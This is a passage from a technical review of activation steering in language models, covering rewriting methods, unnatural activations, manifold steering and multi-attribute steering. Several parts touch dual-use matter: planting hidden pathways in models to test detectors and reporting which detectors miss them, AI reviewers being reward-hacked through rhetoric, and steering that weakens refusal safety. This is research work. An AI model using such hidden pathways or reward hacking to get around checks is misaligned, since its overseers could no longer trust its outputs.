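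The main theoretical objection is that Gumbel noise is only one way to describe the sampling. Another is to lay the tokens end to end on a line, each with a length equal to its probability, and pick the token at a random point. This gives the same probabilities, but if steering lengthens an unrelated token near the start of the line, all later tokens shift and the same point may fall on a different token. With Gumbel noise, a new token can replace the old one only if the intervention multiplies its probability by a larger factor than the old token's. Other noise models have this property too, and Ravfogel and colleagues justify using Gumbel noise partly by its simplicity and its long use in models of human choice.

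Two papers question the choice of the Gumbel model. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an example with three possible outcomes. Observing one of them tells us nothing about which of the other two was more likely, but the Gumbel model still shifts probability from one to the other. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues that such extra constraints lack a clear motivation. The figure of 30% for steering therefore depends partly on the noise model. The ranking of interventions probably depends on it less, since all of them used the same one. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the method to education, reusing the noise behind a student's text with a changed input to generate a counterfactual version of that text.

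### Turning edited vectors back into text

Some interventions edit a vector that represents a whole text. In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) trained a model to reconstruct short biographies from their vectors, so that they could see how such an edit changes the text. They changed the gender in the vector, reconstructed the text, and compared it with a reconstruction from the unedited vector.

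Unedited reconstructions are an essential baseline because reconstruction alone changes the text. Average perplexity under the language model Mistral 7B was 22.6 for the original biographies, 18.2 for the unedited reconstructions, and 18.3 to 19.1 for the edited versions. The edits seem to make the text more fluent when the comparison is with the originals, but they make it very slightly less fluent than the reconstructions.

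With one of the methods, annotators judged 86% of originally male biographies to be female after the edit, up from 10%. Besides the changes to names and pronouns, "Dr." often became "Ms", and edits from female to male made words such as "developer" and "managers" more common. Some of the remaining differences may come from imperfect reconstruction, which sometimes changed numbers and places. The vectors came from a text encoder, not a generator, so the results show what a gender edit changes in that encoder but don't measure the spillover from steering a model while it writes.

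### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, use a similar idea to cancel out the side effects of rewriting. They wanted to know how much a reward model, which scores the quality of answers and helps to train other models, responds to an attribute such as length. Comparing answers that have the attribute with answers that lack it would mix in everything correlated with it. Having GPT-4o rewrite each answer doesn't solve the problem, because GPT-4o also corrects typos when told to change nothing else. They therefore rewrite the answer twice, once to change the attribute and once to change it back, and compare the two rewrites. For an answer y that has the attribute, the estimate is

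R(y″) − R(y′)

where R is the reward, y′ is the rewrite without the attribute, and y″ is the rewrite of y′ that restores it.

One test used film reviews and an attribute that should not affect the reward, whether the review starts with a vowel, with typos added only to the reviews that did. One such review had a reward of −7.6. Rewriting it to start with a consonant also fixed the typos and raised the reward to −5.6, so the single rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2.0 points. Rewriting it again to start with a vowel left the reward at −5.6, so the double rewrite, which compares the two rewritten versions, gives the correct effect of zero. Over the whole set, adding more typos increased the error of the simple comparison and of the single rewrite, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero.

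For real reward models too, the simple comparison gave much larger effects of length and complexity than the double rewrite did, so part of reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be an artefact of the test data. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must not depend on the other attributes. If GPT-4o lengthens texts when making them more formal and shortens them when making them less formal, the changes in length don't cancel, and the method attributes their effect on the reward to formality.

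That is an advantage for measuring the spillover of the rewriting itself. One can replace the reward with a difficulty score. In the earlier example, steering made texts 0.7 harder. Suppose 0.2 of that comes from the model rewriting the text at all, and 0.5 from making it more formal. An informal text with a difficulty of 0 goes to 0.7 when the model makes it formal, and back to 0.2 when the model makes it informal again. The difference between the two rewrites is 0.5, the part due to formality.

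This works only if the general effect of rewriting happens once, as when a model fixes all the typos the first time. If every rewrite makes the text 0.2 harder, the second rewrite ends at 0.4 and the estimate falls to 0.3. Comparing two opposite rewrites of the same original avoids the problem because each text goes through the model once. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) applies this to scientific papers, rewriting each one in opposite directions along the same rhetorical dimension and comparing the scores AI reviewers give the two versions.

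Neither design removes errors that vary from text to text. *VoirDire* (2026) uses rewritten pairs to find out which irrelevant attributes influence model judges. It includes imperfect rewrites as an error term and derives a limit on how much they can distort the result. The limit is useful only if the errors are small compared with the effect of the attribute, so someone still has to check a sample of the rewrites by hand.

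## Comparing a steered model's internal states with its natural ones

Researchers compare a steered model's activations with its natural ones, meaning those it computes from a prompt without intervention. They do this because steered text can match natural text on every measured attribute even when the model produced it in an abnormal way. Steering may push activations to values that no prompt produces, and those values may trigger computation that the model never uses otherwise. If steering formality along a direction works through such computation, its success doesn't show that the model itself uses that direction for formality. The results on one set of prompts are then also a poor guide to the results on others.

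### How interventions leave the natural range

Researchers commonly use activation patching to find out which part of an activation carries an attribute. The method replaces some of the numbers in one activation with the corresponding numbers from another input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that repeating this often enough must produce activations outside the set of natural ones.

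Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the natural activations for one class of input fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. These two lie on its edge:

c + (r, 0) and c + (0, r)

Taking the first number from the first activation and the second from the second gives c + (r, r). This point is √(r² + r²) = r√2 from the centre, 41% farther than the farthest natural activation. Most swaps are less extreme, and if the natural activations are spread evenly over the disc, about one random swap in ten ends outside it.

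In general, swapping coordinates between points in a set always gives another point in the set only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. Among convex sets, which have no dents or holes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes do this. The disc fails because a point in it with a large first coordinate cannot also have a large second one.

Correlated attributes cause the same problem. If one internal number tracked formality and another tracked difficulty, and the two rose together in nearly all texts, raising only the first would create a combination the model has rarely or never had. Successfully changing only one of two correlated attributes will therefore tend to move the model's internal state outside its natural range, so leaving that range isn't a fault in itself.

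Grant and colleagues also measured this divergence in real language models for three kinds of intervention. One added the difference between two mean activations, as many steering methods do. Another replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns which directions to swap by training on the answers the swap should produce. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the points of one set would have to move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, the altered activations were farther from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

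### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some divergence has no effect on later computation. If the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 does not affect the result, because W(h + v) = Wh. If later layers use only the sign of a number, raising it from 0.2 to 3 also changes nothing. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless, at least for claims about what the model outputs. They call divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of that kind but affects the output under intervention.

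Their example is a tiny network with three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The outputs add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. There are two natural inputs of class A and two of class B. Steering adds the mean A activation minus the mean B activation to each B input:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A, natural | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
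| Second A, natural | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both Bs, natural | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, steered towards A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, steered towards A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network now puts both steered inputs in class A, so steering would get a perfect score on a test of efficacy. But the first input reaches class A through unit 3, which is inactive for all four natural inputs. The second reaches it through unit 1, as a natural A input does.

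As a check, Grant and colleagues move the steered activation to the nearest mixture of the natural A activations. The score falls to zero, which they take as confirmation that the effect came from leaving the natural range. This check is not decisive, because the nearest mixture is the midpoint between the two natural A activations, and a midpoint between natural activations can itself be unnatural. The network gives this one a score of zero even though it puts both of the original activations in class A.

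Hidden pathways can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. When a third class, C, is added to the example, the network puts the first steered input in class A if a signal from elsewhere in the context is below 0.75, and in class C if the signal is above 0.75. Without steering, a signal below 1 would never cause this switch to C. If every prompt in a test kept the signal below 0.75, the test would show no side effect.

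### Planting hidden pathways to test detectors

In a real model, nobody knows which successful interventions worked through the wrong mechanism, so there is nothing to check a detector against. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by building hidden pathways into four pretrained models, from GPT-2 small with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

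a = max(0, u · x − b)

where x is the input to a later layer at the last token and u is a chosen direction. The threshold b is slightly above the largest value that u · x reaches on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit therefore outputs zero on all of these prompts, and the model answers them as before. An intervention that pushes x far enough along u switches the unit on, and the unit then pushes the answer one way or the other.

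In one task, the model chose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chose between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen carried out 1.4 million interventions meant to produce the opposite answer, and repeated each one with the planted units switched off. If a successful intervention then lost its effect, it had worked through the wrong mechanism.

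They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. The obvious detector measures the distance between the altered activation and natural ones at the point of intervention. Two versions of it, including one used by Grant and colleagues, scored between 0.20 and 0.62 depending on the model, task and type of pathway. On the pronoun task every score was below 0.5, so the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. A plausible reason is that a planted pathway can change the answer after a small change to the activation, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

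Liu and Chen's own detector looks at what happens in later layers. For each neuron there, it records the range of activity in unaltered runs that gave the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. It then repeats the intervention while holding every neuron within its range, and calculates

contribution = (preference before − preference after) / typical natural preference

where the preference is the difference between the logits of the two answers, in favour of the answer given. A contribution of 1 means that out-of-range activity supplied as much of the preference as the model typically has without intervention.

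This detector scored 0.82 to 1.00 on every model for three of the four types of planted pathway. But these three types drive individual neurons outside their natural range, which is what the detector checks for, and Liu and Chen describe them as sanity checks. The fourth type spreads its effect over 128 neurons and keeps each one within its range, so only the combination is unusual, just as a height of 1.9 metres and a weight of 45 kilograms are each normal for an adult but rarely go together. For this type, the detector scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models.

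A variant that first moves the later activity towards nearby natural activity did better on these combinations. It scored 0.73 to 0.90 for six of the eight pairings of model and task, but 0.57 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for Qwen on pronouns. No detector tested was reliable on all eight.

Interventions trained to produce an answer are especially likely to use a hidden pathway. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models containing the three more visible types, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly from the planted units. Training rewards the right answer regardless of how the model reaches it, so it favors the easiest route. The same applies to training a steering vector on output text. On GPT-2, a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut that share of successes from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

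### What the detector found in unmodified models

Liu and Chen also ran their detector on the four models without planted pathways, and counted a success as suspicious if the contribution was above 1. For standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model and task. The method closest to ordinary steering, which adds a difference between mean activations, reached at most 0.2%, even with strengths up to five times the difference.

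The exception was a restricted form of DAS, which is barred from using the directions that carry most of the variation or the direction that ordinary DAS finds. In Pythia-6.9B, none of its 2,232 successes was suspicious when only one main direction was off limits, though all of them might be expected to come from hidden pathways. This is probably because the model spreads the relevant information over many directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes were suspicious on the choice between "is" and "are", and 10 of 71 on pronouns. Liu and Chen can't confirm that the suspicious successes worked through the wrong mechanism, because there are no planted units to switch off. Holding neurons in range can also make later layers compensate, which distorts the measured contribution.

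To interpret the low rates, they applied the same threshold to the models with planted pathways. It caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the three visible types, but at most 2.6% for unusual combinations of normal activity. The results on unmodified models are therefore good evidence that standard interventions rarely depend on neurons leaving their normal range, but almost no evidence about whether they depend on unusual combinations.

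These interventions also changed the activation at only one token of a short sentence, and the detector covered only some of the computation at the last token. A steering vector that acts on every token of a long answer disturbs the model more, so the 0.2% rate may not apply to it.

### Steered activations that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that almost surely no prompt can put the model in a steered state. The function from prompts to activations is non-surjective, meaning that it does not reach every point in the activation space.

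The proof makes several assumptions:

- The functions inside the layers are real-analytic, which means that near every point they equal their Taylor series. This holds for common choices such as GELU.
- The model's initial weights came from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, and training took a finite number of steps.
- The steering vector is either random or a difference between means, with at least two examples on each side.
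- The computer doesn't round numbers.

For a steered prompt s and any candidate prompt s′, let

g(Θ) = ‖natural activation for s′ − steered activation for s‖²

where Θ stands for the model's weights. The two activations match only if g is zero. Because g is real-analytic in the weights, it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that random weights have no chance of landing in it. Mishra and colleagues construct one choice of weights for which g isn't zero, which rules out the first case. Prompts are sequences of tokens, so one can list them all, and adding up the zero probabilities over the whole list still gives zero.

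A vector equal to the exact difference between two activations would force a match at one token, but there is a proof that the match would almost surely fail at the next token.

The theorem doesn't establish how far a steered activation is from the nearest natural one. The same proof works for adding a random vector a billion times shorter than the activation, which would leave practically every output unchanged. A dart thrown at a ruler will almost surely miss every point that is an exact fraction of its length, but it will land extremely close to one. Computers also round numbers, so exact matches aren't strictly impossible. Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches and rounding to future work, although their experimental results held in a model with heavily rounded numbers.

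Their experiments used three models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and ten prompts for each of two steering vectors, one for refusal and one for a persona. They used an existing algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one matches, then doing the same at each later position. It recovered the prompts from natural activations. With steered activations, it failed at the first token every time, and even the closest token was far from a match.

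This is weak evidence about prompts in general, because the algorithm only looks for prompts of the same length as the original. The first position has only one natural activation for each token in the vocabulary, so a failure to find a match there is unsurprising. When Mishra and colleagues used the closest token at each position anyway, they mostly recovered the original prompt, and the model responded to it as it would without steering.

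They then allowed longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before the request. With 32 or more examples, a small Llama model often behaved as the steered model did, but its activations were farther from the steered ones than without any examples. Similar behaviour therefore doesn't require similar activations, and even if no prompt reproduces the steered activations, a prompt may still produce the same behaviour. For testing specificity, it would be more useful to know whether some prompt produces outputs similar to the steered model's on both the target and off-target attributes.

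Later layers may also reduce the difference between steered and natural activations. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) compares natural activations with artificial ones that have the same mean and covariance. The two could still be told apart by how much an activation's length grew from one layer to the next, with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997 at the best layer of each of three models. As the artificial activations passed through more layers, their growth became more like that of natural ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, in which the layers draw activations towards regions called basins. In Llama 3 8B, refusals and compliant answers fall into different basins, and steering moves activations from one to the other. A steered activation that matches no natural one exactly could therefore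 behave much like a natural one a few layers later.

Their high AUROC is compatible with the low AUROCs Liu and Chen found for distance. It is easier to recognise that an activation is artificial than to recognise that an intervention succeeded only because the activation was artificial.

### Steering along a curve instead of a straight line

If the midpoint between two natural activations can be unnatural, a straight path between them may be the wrong one to take. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, instead move along a manifold, a smooth curve or surface fitted to natural activations. One of their tasks asks Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". They fitted the curve in three steps:

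1. Collect the activations at layer 28 and keep the 64 directions in which they vary most.
2. Average the activations of all questions with the same answer, which gives one point for each day.
3. Draw a smooth curve through the seven points in calendar order, closing it into a loop.

They fitted a second curve to the model's behaviour, meaning its probabilities for each of the seven days and for all other tokens combined. They averaged these probabilities for each answer and took square roots, so that the ordinary distance between two points is a sensible measure of how much the distributions differ. This curve also forms a loop, because when the model spreads its probability over several days, it usually gives some to neighbouring days.

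To steer from h₀ to h₁, the linear method replaces the activation with

(1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

as t goes from 0 to 1. Manifold steering does the same interpolation with positions on the curve, so every intermediate activation stays on it. Steering from Monday to Thursday along the curve moves the model's answer through Tuesday and Wednesday. The straight path cuts across the loop, and the probability tends to jump between days that aren't adjacent.

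The naturalness score measures how far the outputs along a path are from the behaviour curve. For an output distribution p and a natural distribution q, the distance is

−log Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ)

Suppose the steered model gives Monday and Thursday a probability of 0.5 each, and the closest natural distribution gives Monday 0.9 and divides the rest between Sunday and Tuesday. The sum is √(0.5 × 0.9) = 0.67, so the distance is 0.40. Identical distributions have a distance of 0. Wurgaft and colleagues take the distance to the nearest point on the behaviour curve and accumulate it along the path, so a lower total means more natural outputs:

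| Task | Total distance, curved path | Total distance, straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curved paths score about 2.8 times better on average. In a reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the behaviour curve and searched for activations that would produce it. These activations followed the activation curve more closely than a straight line did. For weekdays, their R² was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line, but for ages it was only 0.47.

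The experiment most relevant to specificity used two attributes at once. Wurgaft and colleagues gave the model a long sequence of words from a random walk on a five-by-five grid, with one word for each position, and the model learned from it which words were neighbours. They then fitted a surface to the activations and steered along one of its two coordinates. The model's predictions moved along the matching dimension of the grid and changed little in the other, while steering along straight paths again caused jumps. The method therefore passed a small test of discriminant validity. But the walk could reach every combination of row and column, so these two attributes lacked the strong correlation that makes formality and difficulty hard to separate.

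Both kinds of path begin and end at the same activations, so the naturalness score compares them only between those endpoints. The path makes no difference to someone who wants the answer "Thursday", because they can go directly to the endpoint. The path would matter more for an attribute such as formality, where users often want an intermediate amount.

The advantage of the curve also depends on how one carries out the intervention. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) ran the same four tasks on the instruction-tuned version of the model, and the fitted curve and the straight line scored almost the same (0.1011 and 0.1014 for weekdays, on a different scale from the table above). However, neither method steered well. On weekdays, the model's top answer at the end of the path was the intended one in only 29% of cases, so this isn't a clean failure to replicate.

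Oozeer and colleagues also trained a network to learn the geometry from the model's output probabilities, without labels for individual prompts. Its paths were 12 times more natural on weekdays and 2.4 times more natural on months than those of the better of the other two methods, but less natural on letters and ages. The network reached the intended answer more reliably, partly because it replaced the whole activation of 4,096 numbers while the other methods changed only 64 directions.

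### From weekdays to sentiment and style

All four language tasks have a short list of possible answers in a known order, and the answer is the next thing the model writes. Formality has no such list, and equally formal texts can be about anything, so averaging their activations may produce a point that resembles none of them. The effect of steering is also spread over hundreds of tokens, so no single probability distribution captures it. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal, excessive agreement with the user and outputs of more than one token among the cases they haven't tested.

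Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, come closer to handling open-ended attributes. They trained a diffusion model on a billion natural activations, so it learned what activations normally look like without anyone specifying a curve. To correct a steered activation, they mix it half and half with random noise, then use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The result should be closer to natural activations but keep most of the steering.

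The tests covered positive sentiment, personas, and 500 features from a sparse autoencoder. When the target concept was equally strong, corrected steering produced more fluent text than uncorrected steering. In one example, steering towards scientific testing methods made the model repeat "the determination of the method for", while the corrected version wrote a readable sentence about testing methods. Larger diffusion models gave better results on sentiment. But the method corrects each token's activation separately, so it can't detect an unnatural sequence of individually normal activations.

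A simpler correction is to rescale each steered activation to its original length. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) does this when steering towards fear or sadness, or away from toxicity. Perplexity and repetition still rise sharply beyond a certain steering strength.

Better fluency doesn't imply that steering changes other off-target attributes less. Natural activations reflect correlations in natural text, such as the one between formality and difficulty, so moving a steered activation closer to those for formal text could also make the output harder to read. Luo and colleagues scored only the target concept and fluency, so their results can't show whether this happens. Scoring the same outputs for difficulty and length, with and without the correction and at equal strength of the target, would test it directly.

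## Whether separating the interventions separates their effects

Many researchers try to prevent side effects rather than correct them after steering. They make the interventions for different attributes perpendicular, or sparse enough that each acts on only a few features or tokens. They hope that interventions that don't overlap will have separate effects.

### Projecting out an off-target direction

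Take again a difficulty direction u and a formality direction w, both of length 1, with a cosine of 0.3. Projection removes the part of u that lies along w:

u′ = u − (u · w)w = u − 0.3w

A push of 5u′ changes the formality reading by 5 × (0.3 − 0.3) = 0. It raises the difficulty reading by 5 × (1 − 0.3²) = 4.55, which is 0.91 of the original effect, and increasing the strength by 10% restores the full effect. With a cosine of 0.9, only 0.19 of the effect would remain, and restoring it would take a push 2.3 times as long as the original. The extra push needed after projection therefore grows with the overlap between the two attributes.

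The zero holds for one reading at one layer, and later layers can bring the spillover back. Suppose a later layer sets the formality of the text to

f + max(0, d − 2)

where d and f are the difficulty and formality readings, and both start at 1. Raising d by 1 leaves formality at 1, but raising it by 4 increases formality to 4. A test with small pushes would find no spillover at all.

Most models also rescale activations to a standard length before the main steps of each layer. If an activation consisted only of a difficulty reading of 3 and a formality reading of 4, its length would be 5 and formality would be 0.80 after rescaling to length 1. Adding 3 to difficulty makes the length 7.2, so formality falls to 0.55 even though the push was perpendicular to it. (Real activations have thousands of other numbers, which dilute this effect.)

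Spillover can also return through the generated text. Once a model has written several difficult words, they become part of its context, and it may continue in a more formal style. In Goyal and Daumé's tests, steering along a direction partly perpendicular to genuine refusal still lowered Llama 8B's adversarial safety by 25 points.

### Changing one fact about a city

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether researchers can change one attribute inside a model without changing related ones. Their attributes are facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For a city, these include its country, continent, language and time zone. To test a feature that supposedly encodes the continent, they did the following:

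1. Run Llama 2 7B on a sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city" and record the feature's value.
2. Run the model on "Paris is in the continent of", but give the feature its value for Tokyo. The answer should change from Europe to Asia.
3. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be French.

The cause score is the share of cases in which the targeted fact changes as intended. The isolation score is the share in which the other facts stay the same. The overall score is the average of the two. An intervention that did nothing would get about 50% overall, because the test generally uses questions the model already answers correctly.

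| What the intervention replaces | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| A subspace trained to change the target (DAS) | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| A subspace also trained to keep the other facts | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The sparse autoencoder thus scored slightly lower than making no intervention. This may be partly because it reconstructs activations imperfectly, which alone can change answers.

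The DAS result is the most direct evidence here that orthogonality does not prevent side effects. Swapping values in a subspace leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged, but swapping the subspace that DAS found for a city's continent also changed the model's answer for the city's time zone 62% of the time. Training directly against these side effects, by adding the other facts to the objective, greatly reduced them.

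Even then, country and language remained hard to separate, as did latitude and longitude, though language and continent could be separated. The same pairs were difficult for all five supervised methods. If later layers derive a city's language partly from its country, it may be impossible to change the country at an earlier layer and keep the language.

Later studies got better results from sparse autoencoders. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluated over 200 of them and used training to choose which features to swap. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested sets of features from coarse to fine, did best on this test. *MIB* (2025) found that a city's country, continent and language could generally be separated, though less well in Llama 3.

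In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the test five times on one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. The overall score averaged 0.706, which is hard to compare with the 2024 figures because the model and selection method differ. The standard deviation across runs was only 0.001 for the overall score but 0.019 for the cause score. Since the overall score averages cause and isolation, isolation must have fallen by nearly as much as cause rose. Two interventions with the same overall score can therefore differ in both efficacy and spillover, so studies should report the cause and isolation scores separately.

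Cleaner features don't necessarily give better separation either. The training method in *C²R* (2026) reduced two common defects of sparse autoencoders, the splitting of one concept across several features and the absorption of a general feature into more specific ones. Autoencoders trained with the method scored about the same on the city test as those trained without it.

### Gates and perpendicular vectors in MAT-Steer

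Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, combined sparsity and orthogonality in a method called MAT-Steer. It learns one vector θₜ for each attribute t, and a gate that decides how strongly to apply the vector at each token:

new activation = a + Σ Gₜ(a) θₜ, with Gₜ(a) = σ(wₜ · a + bₜ)

Here, a is the original activation, wₜ and bₜ are learned, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The main training objective makes steered activations from undesirable answers resemble activations from desirable ones. There are also three penalties. The first discourages opening the gates on activations from desirable answers, and the second discourages opening many gates on activations from undesirable answers. The third discourages overlap between the vectors, measured as the sum of the squared cosines between them. After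 steering, the method rescales the activation to its original length.

Nguyen and colleagues trained vectors for truthfulness, toxicity and social bias together. Accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 49.9% to 61.9% for truthfulness, from 48.1% to 57.6% for toxicity and from 51.8% to 60.3% for bias. To see which parts mattered, they tested several versions on the truthfulness questions:

| Version | Accuracy |
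|---|---|
| No steering | 49.91% |
| Main objective only | 53.82% |
| Main objective and orthogonality | 54.37% |
| Main objective and penalty on desirable activations | 55.48% |
| Main objective and sparsity | 56.73% |
| Everything except rescaling | 59.88% |
| Full method | 61.94% |

On its own, the orthogonality penalty added 0.55 points and the sparsity penalty added 2.91. A search over penalty weights between 0 and 1 selected 0.1 for orthogonality and 0.9 for each of the other two penalties. But nobody tested the full method without orthogonality, so it might matter more in combination. The table also has no results for toxicity or bias, where less interference from the truthfulness vector should appear.

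Rescaling partly counteracts orthogonality. In the earlier example with readings of 3 and 4, adding 3 to difficulty and shrinking the activation back to length 5 lowers the formality reading from 4 to 2.8. But accuracy rose by 2.1 points with rescaling, which suggests that strict separation wasn't the main reason the method worked.

Gating reduces the spillover ratio only if it selects tokens where the target effect is large relative to the spillover. If every token contributes equally to both, steering a fifth of the tokens cuts both effects to a fifth and leaves the ratio unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues compared their gates with steering all tokens and with steering random ones, and the gates gave the highest accuracy on all three tests. However, the unsteered scores in that comparison match their results for Qwen 2.5 7B, while the MAT-Steer scores match their results for Llama, so the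 size of the advantage is unclear.

### One rotation for several attributes

Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) note in *ORBIT* that separately computed steering vectors can cancel or reinforce one another. Their method builds a small subspace that contains the directions for all the target attributes. At each token, it checks which attributes have a negative reading and gives the most negative ones the most weight in a combined direction. It then turns the part of the activation inside the subspace towards this direction without changing its length, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. An optional extra push strengthens the effect.

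They also tested a more direct use of orthogonality, in which they rotated the activation for one attribute and then kept only the part of the second update that was perpendicular to the first attribute's plane. For empathy and sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), a model judge gave these scores out of 10:

| Method, on Llama 3.2 3B | Empathy | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.75 | 1.94 |
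| Sum of separate rotations | 6.88 | 1.88 |
| Perpendicular updates, empathy first | 7.56 | 2.00 |
| Perpendicular updates, sycophancy first | 7.25 | 2.00 |
| ORBIT | 8.75 | 3.44 |

Perpendicular updates barely changed sycophancy in either order. ORBIT raised both, and Ghasemi and colleagues attribute this to the shared subspace. The extra push may also have helped, since it accounted for much of the gain elsewhere. Across pairs of traits in Qwen 2.5 7B, the average target score was 2.43 without the push and 3.51 with it.

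Their main measure, geometric gain, is the geometric mean of the absolute changes in the target attributes, made negative unless every attribute improved. Changes of 4 and 1 give a gain of 2, while changes of 4 and −1 give −2. ORBIT's average gain was positive for every model, dataset and number of attributes in the main comparison. For pairs of personality traits in Llama 3.2 3B, the average gain was 2.32, compared with 0.49 for adding the vectors. But the average can be positive even when some attributes get worse. With three conversational tones in the same model, it was 0.02, while the weakest of the three tones fell by 0.99 points on average.

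The MAT-Steer and ORBIT papers report conflicting results for MAT-Steer. Nguyen and colleagues report that it beat every alternative they tried on a dataset of helpfulness ratings. When Ghasemi and colleagues used the same dataset to make Llama 3 8B more helpful, more coherent and less wordy, MAT-Steer made all three worse. ORBIT left helpfulness about the same and improved the other two. The prompts, models and scoring differed between the papers, so neither result settles how well learned orthogonality works.

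Both papers mostly score attributes that they are trying to improve. Those scores test whether the goals conflict, not whether each intervention affects only its own attribute. If the empathy vector also makes a model more sycophantic, that spillover counts as a success when increasing sycophancy is another goal. ORBIT kept accuracy within three points on most general-ability tests, but a test of discriminant validity would steer empathy alone and score the other traits.

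### Angles as predictors

In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) propose that steering vectors combine well when they are nearly perpendicular. They computed vectors for output language, conciseness and refusal in four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and added each vector at the layer where it worked best. The cosines between the three kinds of vector were close to zero, except that those between language and conciseness were slightly positive in late layers.

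Steering language and refusal together beat a prompt that asked for both changes, while steering language and conciseness together generally did worse than the prompt. This fits the proposal, but there are other explanations. Models often refused the language-and-refusal prompt, which made it easier to beat. Conciseness was measured by counting tokens, and some languages need more tokens for the same content. An answer with half the content of an English original, in a language that needs 1.5 times as many tokens, would seem only 25% shorter. The overlap also appeared in late layers, whereas the vectors were added to early and middle ones. Kang and colleagues call their support for the link preliminary.

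In ORBIT's tests, more strongly opposed directions didn't always conflict more when combined. The directions for concise and expert writing had a cosine of −0.45 at one middle layer, so adding them should have caused more conflict than adding those for empathy and sycophancy, which are less opposed. Yet summing the separate rotations slightly raised both conciseness, from 5.75 to 6.06, and expertise, from 7.50 to 7.63, while the same method failed to raise sycophancy. The same two tones can also be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another, so a single angle can't describe how two attributes relate across a whole model.

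In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models' summaries of conversations, news and scientific papers towards a topic, sentiment, toxicity or reading level. To check for entanglement, they scored the summaries on the attributes they weren't steering. Most of these scores stayed about the same until steering was strong enough to damage the text. Their steering vectors came from pairs of texts designed to differ mainly in the target attribute, which may have helped keep the other scores stable.

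In the exception, steering Qwen 3 32B towards toxicity made its summaries more negative, but steering sentiment didn't noticeably change toxicity. Braun and colleagues suggest that this is because negative text need not be toxic. Safety training may also have hidden an effect, since even steering directly towards toxicity rarely produced toxic text at moderate strengths. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't be used to predict that steering one attribute will affect the other but not the reverse.

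Strong steering also made the models invent facts. For example, models steered towards positive sentiment sometimes added good news that wasn't in the source. Nobody could have predicted this from the angles between the four steering vectors, because none of the vectors represents faithfulness to the source.

### Where geometry can help a behavioural test

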